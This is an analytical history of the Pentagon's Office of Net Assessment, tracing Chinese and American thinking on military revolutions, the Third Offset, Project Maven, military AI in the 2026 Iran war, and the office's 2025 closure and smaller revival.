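Wang's article is available in English because the office helped pay for the translation. Michael Pillsbury, a China specialist whose work Marshall had supported since the 1970s, included it in a collection that the office sponsored jointly with the Atlantic Council, a Washington policy institute. Pillsbury explains in *Chinese Views of Future Warfare* (revised edition, 1998) that the project began in March 1995, when the Academy of Military Science received an Atlantic Council delegation. Over four days the visitors met more than fifty Chinese experts and obtained a hundred military books and journals. Most of the articles in the collection came from the academy's journal and had first appeared between 1994 and 1996.

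Pillsbury's way of finding material limits what can be concluded from it. Chinese officers recommended authors to him and told him that about fifteen of the country's best strategists never published openly. Generals could not write openly about current military issues but had more freedom to speculate about the distant future, so he collected articles on future war. A reader of the collection could easily conclude that the PLA thought about little else. It includes an article by a Senior Colonel Chen Zhou, who may be the later general, but the article is about local and limited war and is not in the book's section on the RMA.

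Pillsbury's second book for the office, published in 2000, partly corrected this impression. He drew on more than 200 Chinese authors and sorted the military writers into three schools. The first still prepared for a "People's War", in which militia and regular troops would wear down an invader over many years. The second expected short "local wars" near China's borders. The third, the RMA school, wanted to attack satellites and command networks. It was the smallest and newest, and no senior leader had endorsed it. About 80% of the PLA was then best suited to a People's War, with equipment designed in the 1950s and 1960s.

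Several of the forecasts in that book were badly wrong. RMA enthusiasts expected the United States to lose its lead in the new kind of warfare within a decade, and Chinese civilian researchers expected Japan to match American national power by 2010 and China to rank only eighth. The book is more useful as a record of what Chinese officers wanted to build.

Marshall's interest in China outlasted his time in office. Erickson (2019), a specialist on the Chinese navy, recalled briefing him at the Pentagon and later receiving his endorsements for books on Chinese naval shipbuilding and on coercion at sea short of war.

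### Informatized warfare and the missile build-up

The RMA school's ideas entered official policy in stages. In January 1993 China's leaders told the PLA to prepare for local wars under "high-technology" conditions. The 2004 defence white paper adopted an "RMA with Chinese characteristics" centred on "informationalization", and new strategic guidelines that year replaced "high-technology" with "informatized". In informatized warfare, information networks connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, and each side tries to break the other's network while protecting its own.

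Dai Qingmin, a major general on the General Staff, worked out how a weaker army might do this. He assumed that a strong opponent's network would survive any single attack, so he argued that the PLA should strike the network's sensors, communications and command posts together or in a planned series, using both conventional and electronic weapons. The PLA would need superiority only at the place and time that mattered. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, showing that it could reach one part of such a network. At the end of 2015 it put much of its space, cyber and electronic warfare work under a new Strategic Support Force, which it broke up in 2024.

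The missile programme had a more immediate cause. In 1995 and 1996 China fired ballistic missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States responded by sending two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China had no good way to threaten them. Over the next two decades it built the DF-21D, a ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 kilometres and a warhead that can steer towards a ship, and the DF-26, which can reach the American bases on Guam. A 1987 treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from having land-based missiles of these ranges, but China had not signed it. In 2024 the Pentagon reported that the PLA had about 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles.

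An attacker needs only coordinates to target an airfield, but a carrier travelling at 30 knots covers about 14 kilometres in fifteen minutes. To hit it, the PLA must find it with satellites, aircraft or long-range radar, identify it among other ships, pass its position to a launcher and update that position quickly enough for the warhead's sensor to detect the ship. If the Americans jam or deceive any part of this chain, the missile may miss. China has tested these weapons but has never used them in war, so nobody outside the PLA can be confident how well the chain works. Even so, American planners have to keep carriers further away or accept more risk, much as Krepinevich forecast in 1992.

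### Would China have reached the same conclusions without Marshall?

Chinese strategists probably took the idea mostly from Soviet writing. General Mi Zhenyu discussed a military-technical revolution in a 1988 book, before the Gulf War and before Marshall commissioned his assessment. Chinese military science followed the Soviet model of official forecasting, and Chinese authors in the 1990s knew Ogarkov's work. Some used the Soviet phrase "third military technical revolution" without citing Soviet journals.

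The Gulf War then gave the Chinese leadership an urgent reason to act. The coalition took six weeks to defeat Iraq's army, which resembled the PLA in being large and having much Soviet and some Chinese equipment. The academy and China's National Defense University published more than forty books that drew on the war. M. Taylor Fravel, who studies Chinese strategy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traces China's 1993 change of strategy to the war in *Active Defense* (2019). That change came seven months before the first of Marshall's two memos on the RMA. Chinese strategists drew a similar lesson from the 1999 Kosovo campaign, during which American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

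Marshall's influence is easier to see in Chinese strategists' vocabulary than in the weapons China bought. His name carried weight with Wang Pufeng, and American writing on the RMA gave reformers a respectable foreign argument against colleagues who wanted to keep preparing for a People's War. That writing may have made the reformers bolder or quicker. But the Taiwan crisis explains the anti-ship missiles better than anything Marshall wrote, and Chen's compliment is not evidence that Marshall changed China's purchases.

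### The Third Offset

The office is more clearly connected to an early American response to the missiles. In 2008 it funded an Air Force war game, Pacific Vision, about a war with a China-like opponent. CSBA took up the problem and developed "AirSea Battle", a plan to blind Chinese sensors and destroy missile launchers, some of them deep inside the mainland. The Washington Post described Marshall's role in a critical article in August 2012. Opponents of the plan warned that Chinese leaders might mistake such strikes for an attack on their nuclear forces. The Pentagon dropped the name in 2015.

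According to an article published by CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, the United States lost its advantage because information technology became cheaper and precision weapons, satellites and cyber tools became easier to get. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the secretary of defence, announced a Defense Innovation Initiative in response and put his deputy, Robert Work, in charge. The effort became known as the Third Offset. An offset strategy uses a technical advantage to make up for a rival's advantage in numbers, geography or matching weapons. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet forces in the 1950s, and on precision-guided munitions from the 1970s.

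Work, a retired Marine colonel, argued that this second advantage was running out because China and Russia had matched American guided weapons, at least near their own borders. He was particularly interested in the "battle network", which he described in speeches as the American name for the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex. He also repeated Ogarkov's comparison with nuclear weapons.

If both sides can hit whatever they find, the advantage goes to the one that finds and decides faster. Suppose a ship's crew needs ten seconds to assign an interceptor to each of sixty incoming missiles. That takes ten minutes, by which time many of the missiles may have arrived. Work concluded that machines would have to take over some of this work, and in December 2015 he listed five areas for investment:

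- learning systems that recognise patterns and react faster than people can, as in cyber defence
- machines that help a person decide, such as the F-35 fighter's helmet, which combines data from many sensors into one display
- devices that help a person carry out a task, such as wearable electronics
- crewed and uncrewed systems that fight together, such as Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones
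- networked, partly autonomous weapons that keep working under jamming and cyber attack

His favourite example of the second was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. He took this to show that a good way of working with a machine could matter more than individual skill. The example is less convincing now because chess programs soon became so strong that a human partner added little.

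Work's ties to the office are well documented. He directed war games for it while at CSBA in the 2000s. In January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley published *20YY*, a study of robotic warfare whose title recalls the office's 20XX games. Robert Martinage, who co-wrote the report on those games, wrote CSBA's proposal for a new offset strategy later that year. Like Marshall, Work insisted that technology would not be enough on its own.

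The claim that the office caused the Third Offset is only an inference. Hagel's initiative included a Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, named after the 1970s effort that had led to Assault Breaker, and that history is mainly DARPA's. Marshall retired less than two months after Hagel announced the initiative. His office had helped shape the thinking of the people who designed it and had supplied much of their language, but there seems to be no public record that the office designed the initiative itself.

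### Project Maven and the end of the label

The best-known product of this period was Project Maven, which Work created with a memo of 26 April 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's staff had people label objects such as vehicles and buildings in thousands of images, trained image-recognition software on those images, and gave the software to analysts working on the campaign against Islamic State. The first version was in use by the end of the year. It flagged objects for a person to check and did not choose targets. Nothing on the public record directly ties the Office of Net Assessment to the project.

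Work left the Pentagon in July 2017, and the "Third Offset" label soon fell out of use. The National Defense Strategy of January 2018 kept the emphasis on China, Russia, AI and autonomy but did not use the term. That June the Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The same month, after thousands of its employees protested, Google told staff that it would not renew its Maven contract. Other companies took over the work, and Maven had grown into a large targeting system by the time American forces used it in the 2026 war on Iran.

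The programme did not restore the lead that Work wanted. In 2019 he and Greg Grant argued in *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* that China had been pursuing its own offset strategy for two decades and was close to technological parity.

### Intelligentized warfare

China's name for the next stage is "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would improve decision-making as networks improved the sharing of information. Elsa Kania traced the idea's origin in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security. She found that PLA strategists had followed the Third Offset closely and worried that it would put the PLA behind again. They were also deeply impressed when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 at Go, a game that Chinese writers have long associated with strategy. Some took the result as a sign that AI could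 eventually help to command a battle. Kania's title comes from a Chinese officer's term for the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to follow.

Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization at the Communist Party congress in October 2017. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, dates the term's first mention at a congress to 2022, but it appears in the 2017 congress report.

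Some American experts suspected that Chinese theorists were overrating AI and overlooking its weaknesses. To check, Takagi, a Japanese colonel, read all the roughly 370 articles on military theory in *PLA Daily* in 2023. He found that 132, more than a third, discussed intelligentization. Of those 132, 40 were about command decisions, 27 about unmanned weapons, 14 about influencing what people think and feel, and 10 about understanding the battlefield.

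The articles warn that software learns from labelled data, while intercepted signals and reconnaissance images come without labels and the enemy is trying to falsify them. They also warn that weapons could escape control and that machines could escalate a crisis before political leaders can react. Some conclude that people will remain decisive in war, but others are much less cautious. One argument is that because AI gets high marks in law and biology examinations, there is a good chance it will surpass most commanders. However, an examination has a fixed set of questions and no enemy.

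Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the risks and is betting on AI anyway, because its writers believe that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. He seems right that the writers are not naive. But he does not count the articles that give warnings, so it is hard to tell how common caution is, and newspaper essays do not show whether that caution affects what the PLA buys or how it trains. The models the writers discussed, such as the ChatGPT of 2023, are also several generations old.

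The older vocabulary is still in use. Meia Nouwens's chapter on AI in *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* (Frohman, Rausch and colleagues, 2025) has "New Revolution in Military Affairs" in its title. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has not tested its informatized forces or its plans for intelligentized ones against a capable enemy.

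## AI competition and the closing and return of the office, 2015–2026

### Baker's directorship

James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over from Marshall in May 2015. Ashton Carter, then secretary of defence, wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as the long-range studies the office was known for, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*.

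One of the fuller public accounts of Baker's tenure is a letter from the Office of Net Assessment (2020) to Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who was investigating its contracts. Baker wrote that the office had published two large net assessments since 2016, both highly classified, and that it requested about 50 studies a year. Over the previous twenty years it had done more work on China than on any other subject. In the previous three years, officials had used its work in at least four briefings to the president.

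The office also studied what would happen if a war with China or Russia dragged on. Krepinevich, in *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust*, writes that Carter was surprised by the choice of topic in 2016 but let the work go ahead. The study called for much larger stockpiles of munitions. It warned that the United States was short of rare-earth metals and skilled workers and could not quickly increase weapons production. The war in Ukraine exposed much the same problems after 2022. The study looks like a success, but the evidence is a summary by a former member of the office, so it is hard to judge how specific the warnings were.

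### What is known of the office's work on AI

Very little of the office's own work on AI is public. It held a summer study on AI in 2016. Its invitations for research proposals listed "machine intelligence" among topics such as space, war games and future naval warfare. A footnote in DoD OIG's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment’s Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) defines the term as machine learning, automated reasoning, human-computer interaction and robotics. So the office was willing to pay for research on AI, but the list does not show what it bought or concluded.

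In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* through Harvard's Belfer Center, a study they had written for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology, and examined how the government had managed each one. They concluded that AI could change national security as much as any of these, by altering military power, the control of information and the economy. They thank Matthew Daniels of the Office of Net Assessment in the acknowledgements, which suggests he helped them but doesn't show that the office shared their conclusions.

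Daniels later wrote *National Power After AI* (2021) with Ben Chang for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This, too, was not an assessment by the office. They argued that AI could change how countries create power and their reasons for using it against one another, a subject closer to Marshall's interests than a comparison of weapons.

### Mahnken's comparison of the United States and China

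Others have publicly applied something like the office's method to AI. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, runs CSBA, the institute that Krepinevich once directed. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) briefly compared the American and Chinese positions for a House committee. He organised the testimony, like a net assessment, around asymmetries, the current state of the competition and ways to keep an advantage over the long term, though he did not call it one.

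He first warned that nobody can reliably predict how AI will develop or when people will adopt it. He then compared how the two countries innovate. American companies invent, and the government helps by becoming a customer and, where necessary, a regulator. China is a "fast follower" that adopts and improves other countries' inventions.

Mahnken also expected each country to use AI differently. He described China as a low-trust society whose ruling party would want AI to strengthen its control. The PLA treats war as a science, so it would look for systems that give commanders the "optimum" solution. Americans treat war more as an art and would want AI that makes individuals more effective, but they are more cautious about adopting new technology.

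Mahnken thought the United States started with great strength but could lose it by holding back its own development out of fear or by carelessly letting China take its inventions and data. He wanted the government to buy AI for vital purposes and to work out countermeasures against China's efforts to obtain American data.

The testimony shows how net assessment directs attention to habits and institutions that a count of AI models would miss. But it is only three pages long and omits most of what a full assessment would include. Mahnken gave no trends in chips, spending or trained engineers, and no scenario in which the two sides' systems confront each other. His account of the PLA is also simpler than the evidence supports, since Takagi's survey of *PLA Daily* found Chinese writers divided over how far to trust AI in command.

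### Iran and the question of a new revolution

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gave believers in an AI revolution their largest example so far. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, citing The Washington Post, attributes this partly to Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven.

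Maven combines video, radar, intercepted signals and older databases, and recommends targets. According to Vision of Humanity, an officer then reviews each recommendation and either authorises a strike or sends it up for further approval. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, turned intelligence reports into plain language for the officers. On 4 March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

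Michael Brown, who led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit from 2018 to 2022, called the conflict "the first AI war", according to Gulf Times' *The integration of AI in US military*. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security spoke to CNN of an "age of AI warfare", as quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. Their best argument is that modern sensors produce far more data than analysts can read, so a force that sorts it by machine can do things that a larger staff could not. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* likewise describes the first day's pace as beyond what people could have achieved alone.

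During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air forces used nearly 1,000 bombs and missiles a day. The campaign in Iran averaged around 500 targets a day over its opening weeks. One target often takes several weapons, so this campaign may well have been faster, but the difference does not look like the tenfold gain that Krepinevich associated with a military revolution.

John Arquilla, a defence analyst, was much more negative about the bombing. He is not a habitual sceptic about technology; in 1993 he and David Ronfeldt wrote one of the best-known early articles on how information would transform war. His *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026) argued that AI had greatly increased the number of attacks without making bombing decisive, and that a thinking enemy can scatter and disguise its important assets. After a month of heavy bombing, Iran was still firing some missiles, launching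 many drones and laying sea mines, and it could still threaten the world's oil supply. Arquilla placed the bombing of Iran in a long line of American air campaigns, including those in Korea and Vietnam, that had failed to achieve their aims.

Arquilla also thought that speed made mistakes more likely. On the first day, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard site and killed about 150 people, 120 of them children. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, he blamed targeting data from before the school opened, which nobody had checked against recent satellite images. People had still made the decision to strike, so he called it "a terrible man-machine failure".

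Arquilla calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each. The Air Force's goal of 1,000 an hour would leave less than four seconds. These figures assume that one person approves the targets one after another. Twenty teams working around the clock could spend nearly an hour on each of 500 daily targets, but at 1,000 an hour they would have little more than a minute per target. His worry is therefore better founded for the Air Force's goal than for what happened in Iran.

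Whether bombing alone can win a war is also a separate question from whether AI is changing how wars are fought. Marshall's definition of a revolution in military affairs is a better test, because it requires new operational concepts and organisations as well as new technology. The American campaign does poorly on this test. AI sped up finding and striking targets, but planners in 1991 would have recognised both the process and the kind of air campaign it served. Iran's response with mines and drones is closer to Krepinevich's 1992 forecast of how a weaker state could close a strait.

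Arquilla sees a better candidate in Ukraine, where he thinks the use of AI in drones heralds "a transformation in military affairs". Ukraine has many more drones than trained operators, so one person guides several drones to an area, picks the targets, and leaves the final attack to software. The software can also take over when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Arquilla expects later drones to need no link and to attack in coordinated swarms from every direction.

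Ukraine also changed its organisation, making unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024. Marshall had worried that computers, like electric motors, would never produce a branch with its own champions, but drones may be an exception. Arquilla credits AI-equipped drones with helping to slow Russia's advance to below the British pace on the Somme in 1916, but minefields, artillery and ordinary piloted drones also slowed it, and the effects are hard to separate.

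In late October, specialists were still discussing whether a revolution was under way and whether it amounted to more than drones and AI (Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues, 2026, *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, War on the Rocks podcast).

### The contract disputes

The office was in a poor position to contribute to this debate because the Pentagon had closed it in 2025 and reopened it in a smaller form before the war began. Its troubles had started with a contractor, Stefan Halper, an American professor at Cambridge. In 2018 news reports identified him as an FBI informant in the investigation of Russian contacts with Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The office had given him four contracts between 2012 and 2016, worth $1.05 million, for studies mostly about China. Grassley asked whether the money had served a political purpose.

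The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed all four contracts and made no finding that it had (DoD OIG 2019). Halper delivered the studies, and only one set of papers was late. But he had promised interviews with senior officials and experts, and the office could not show that they had taken place. Of the 2,255 footnotes in his work, 12 cited an interview. Staff told the inspector general that they cared more about what a study contained than whom its author had met, and that they treated other contractors the same way. That is a defensible way to judge an essay, but it left the office unable to show that it had received everything it paid for.

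Between October 2015 and December 2020 the office had 92 research and support contracts worth $35.4 million. A later, wider audit examined 23 of them, found faults in every one, and concluded that officials had wrongly approved $9.8 million in invoices. In most cases the fault was procedural, because the people approving the invoices were trained for the job but had not been appointed to it by letter. A separate Pentagon contracting office was supposed to issue those letters within 14 days, but on average the contracts went 278 days without one. The auditors were more concerned about two service contracts, for which the office had no documented way of checking that it had received $4.1 million of work.

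Grassley also charged that the office no longer did its main job. In 2020 he said it had not completed a net assessment since 2007, and he proposed a law that would require one every year and cut the office's budget to $10 million. Baker's letter contradicts him. Besides the two large assessments, Baker described one that the office had briefed to new members of Congress at the request of Senators James Inhofe and Jack Reed. He sent both senators a copy of the letter, so inventing the assessment would have been a considerable risk. Grassley may have meant something narrower by a net assessment, but he repeated the claim in 2025 without explaining the difference.

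Grassley's complaint about secrecy was stronger. When he asked for a list of contracts with titles and costs, Baker classified the whole list. The inspector general later published the contract numbers, dates and invoice totals for the audit sample, so it is hard to see why the office had to keep every item secret. Grassley also mocked two old studies, one on whether Americans are a "warlike people" (about $48,000) and one on what Vladimir Putin's movements might reveal about his brain (about $31,000). Baker defended both as suitable work for an office that has to study how Americans and foreign leaders behave.

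### The closure in March 2025

Grassley (2025) told the new secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, in a letter on 7 February that the office "has lost its way". On 13 March Hegseth ordered the office's "disestablishment" in a memo. He sent civilian staff to other Pentagon jobs and military staff back to their services, and told officials to cancel the office's contracts. He also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office in line with his priorities.

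The Pentagon justified the order as a way to focus resources on urgent problems, but closing the office would save little money. The office had about a dozen staff and cost $10–20 million a year, according to *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Even $20 million is only about 0.002% of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget.

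Politics probably played a part. The day after the order, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Yang Zi, in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary for the Singapore institute RSIS, took this as evidence that political resentment was at least one motive. During Trump's first administration, however, David Norquist, then deputy secretary of defence, had written that the office's recent studies were "analytically rigorous" and useful to senior officials.

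Mahnken objected that the Pentagon was giving up an office built for long competitions just as it faced another, with China. Reed called the decision "shortsighted". Krepinevich pointed out that two earlier secretaries had considered similar steps early in their terms. In 1997 Cohen thought of moving the office to the National War College, and in 2013 Hagel looked into closing it, until six former secretaries from both parties urged him to keep it.

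Krepinevich's best example of the office's value was the B-1 bomber, which President Jimmy Carter cancelled in 1977. The office argued that Soviet leaders were obsessed with air attack and would spend heavily to defend their enormous border against a new bomber. This argument helped persuade the Reagan administration to revive the programme in 1981. American analysts later calculated that Moscow had spent about ten times as much on air defence as Washington had spent on bombers. But the Soviets were already spending lavishly on air defence before 1981, so the ratio does not show how much the B-1 added to Soviet spending. Krepinevich also claimed that the office made the CIA raise its estimate of the Soviet defence burden, but he left out the agency's own corrections.

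The critics' one complaint unrelated to contracts was that the office had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant ones. The war games of the 1990s and 2000s largely support this. Yang overstated the loss when he called the closure "a major win for China", because CSBA, RAND and other parts of the government also study the PLA. He argued more convincingly that analysts who depend on a secretary's approval may start to write what the secretary wants to read.

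### The restored office

Hegseth brought the office back in October 2025, seven months after he ordered a plan to be delivered within 30 days. It returned with a smaller budget, and The Washington Post called the change a downgrade in a headline on 24 October. The Pentagon does not seem to have published the new budget or any work by the restored office in 2026.

There also seems to be no public directive stating whom the director now reports to. The reporting line may matter more than the money, because Marshall's direct access to the secretary kept officials in between from blocking or weakening the office's findings. A director who reports to one of those officials could keep the title and the method but lose much of the independence that Krepinevich was defending.
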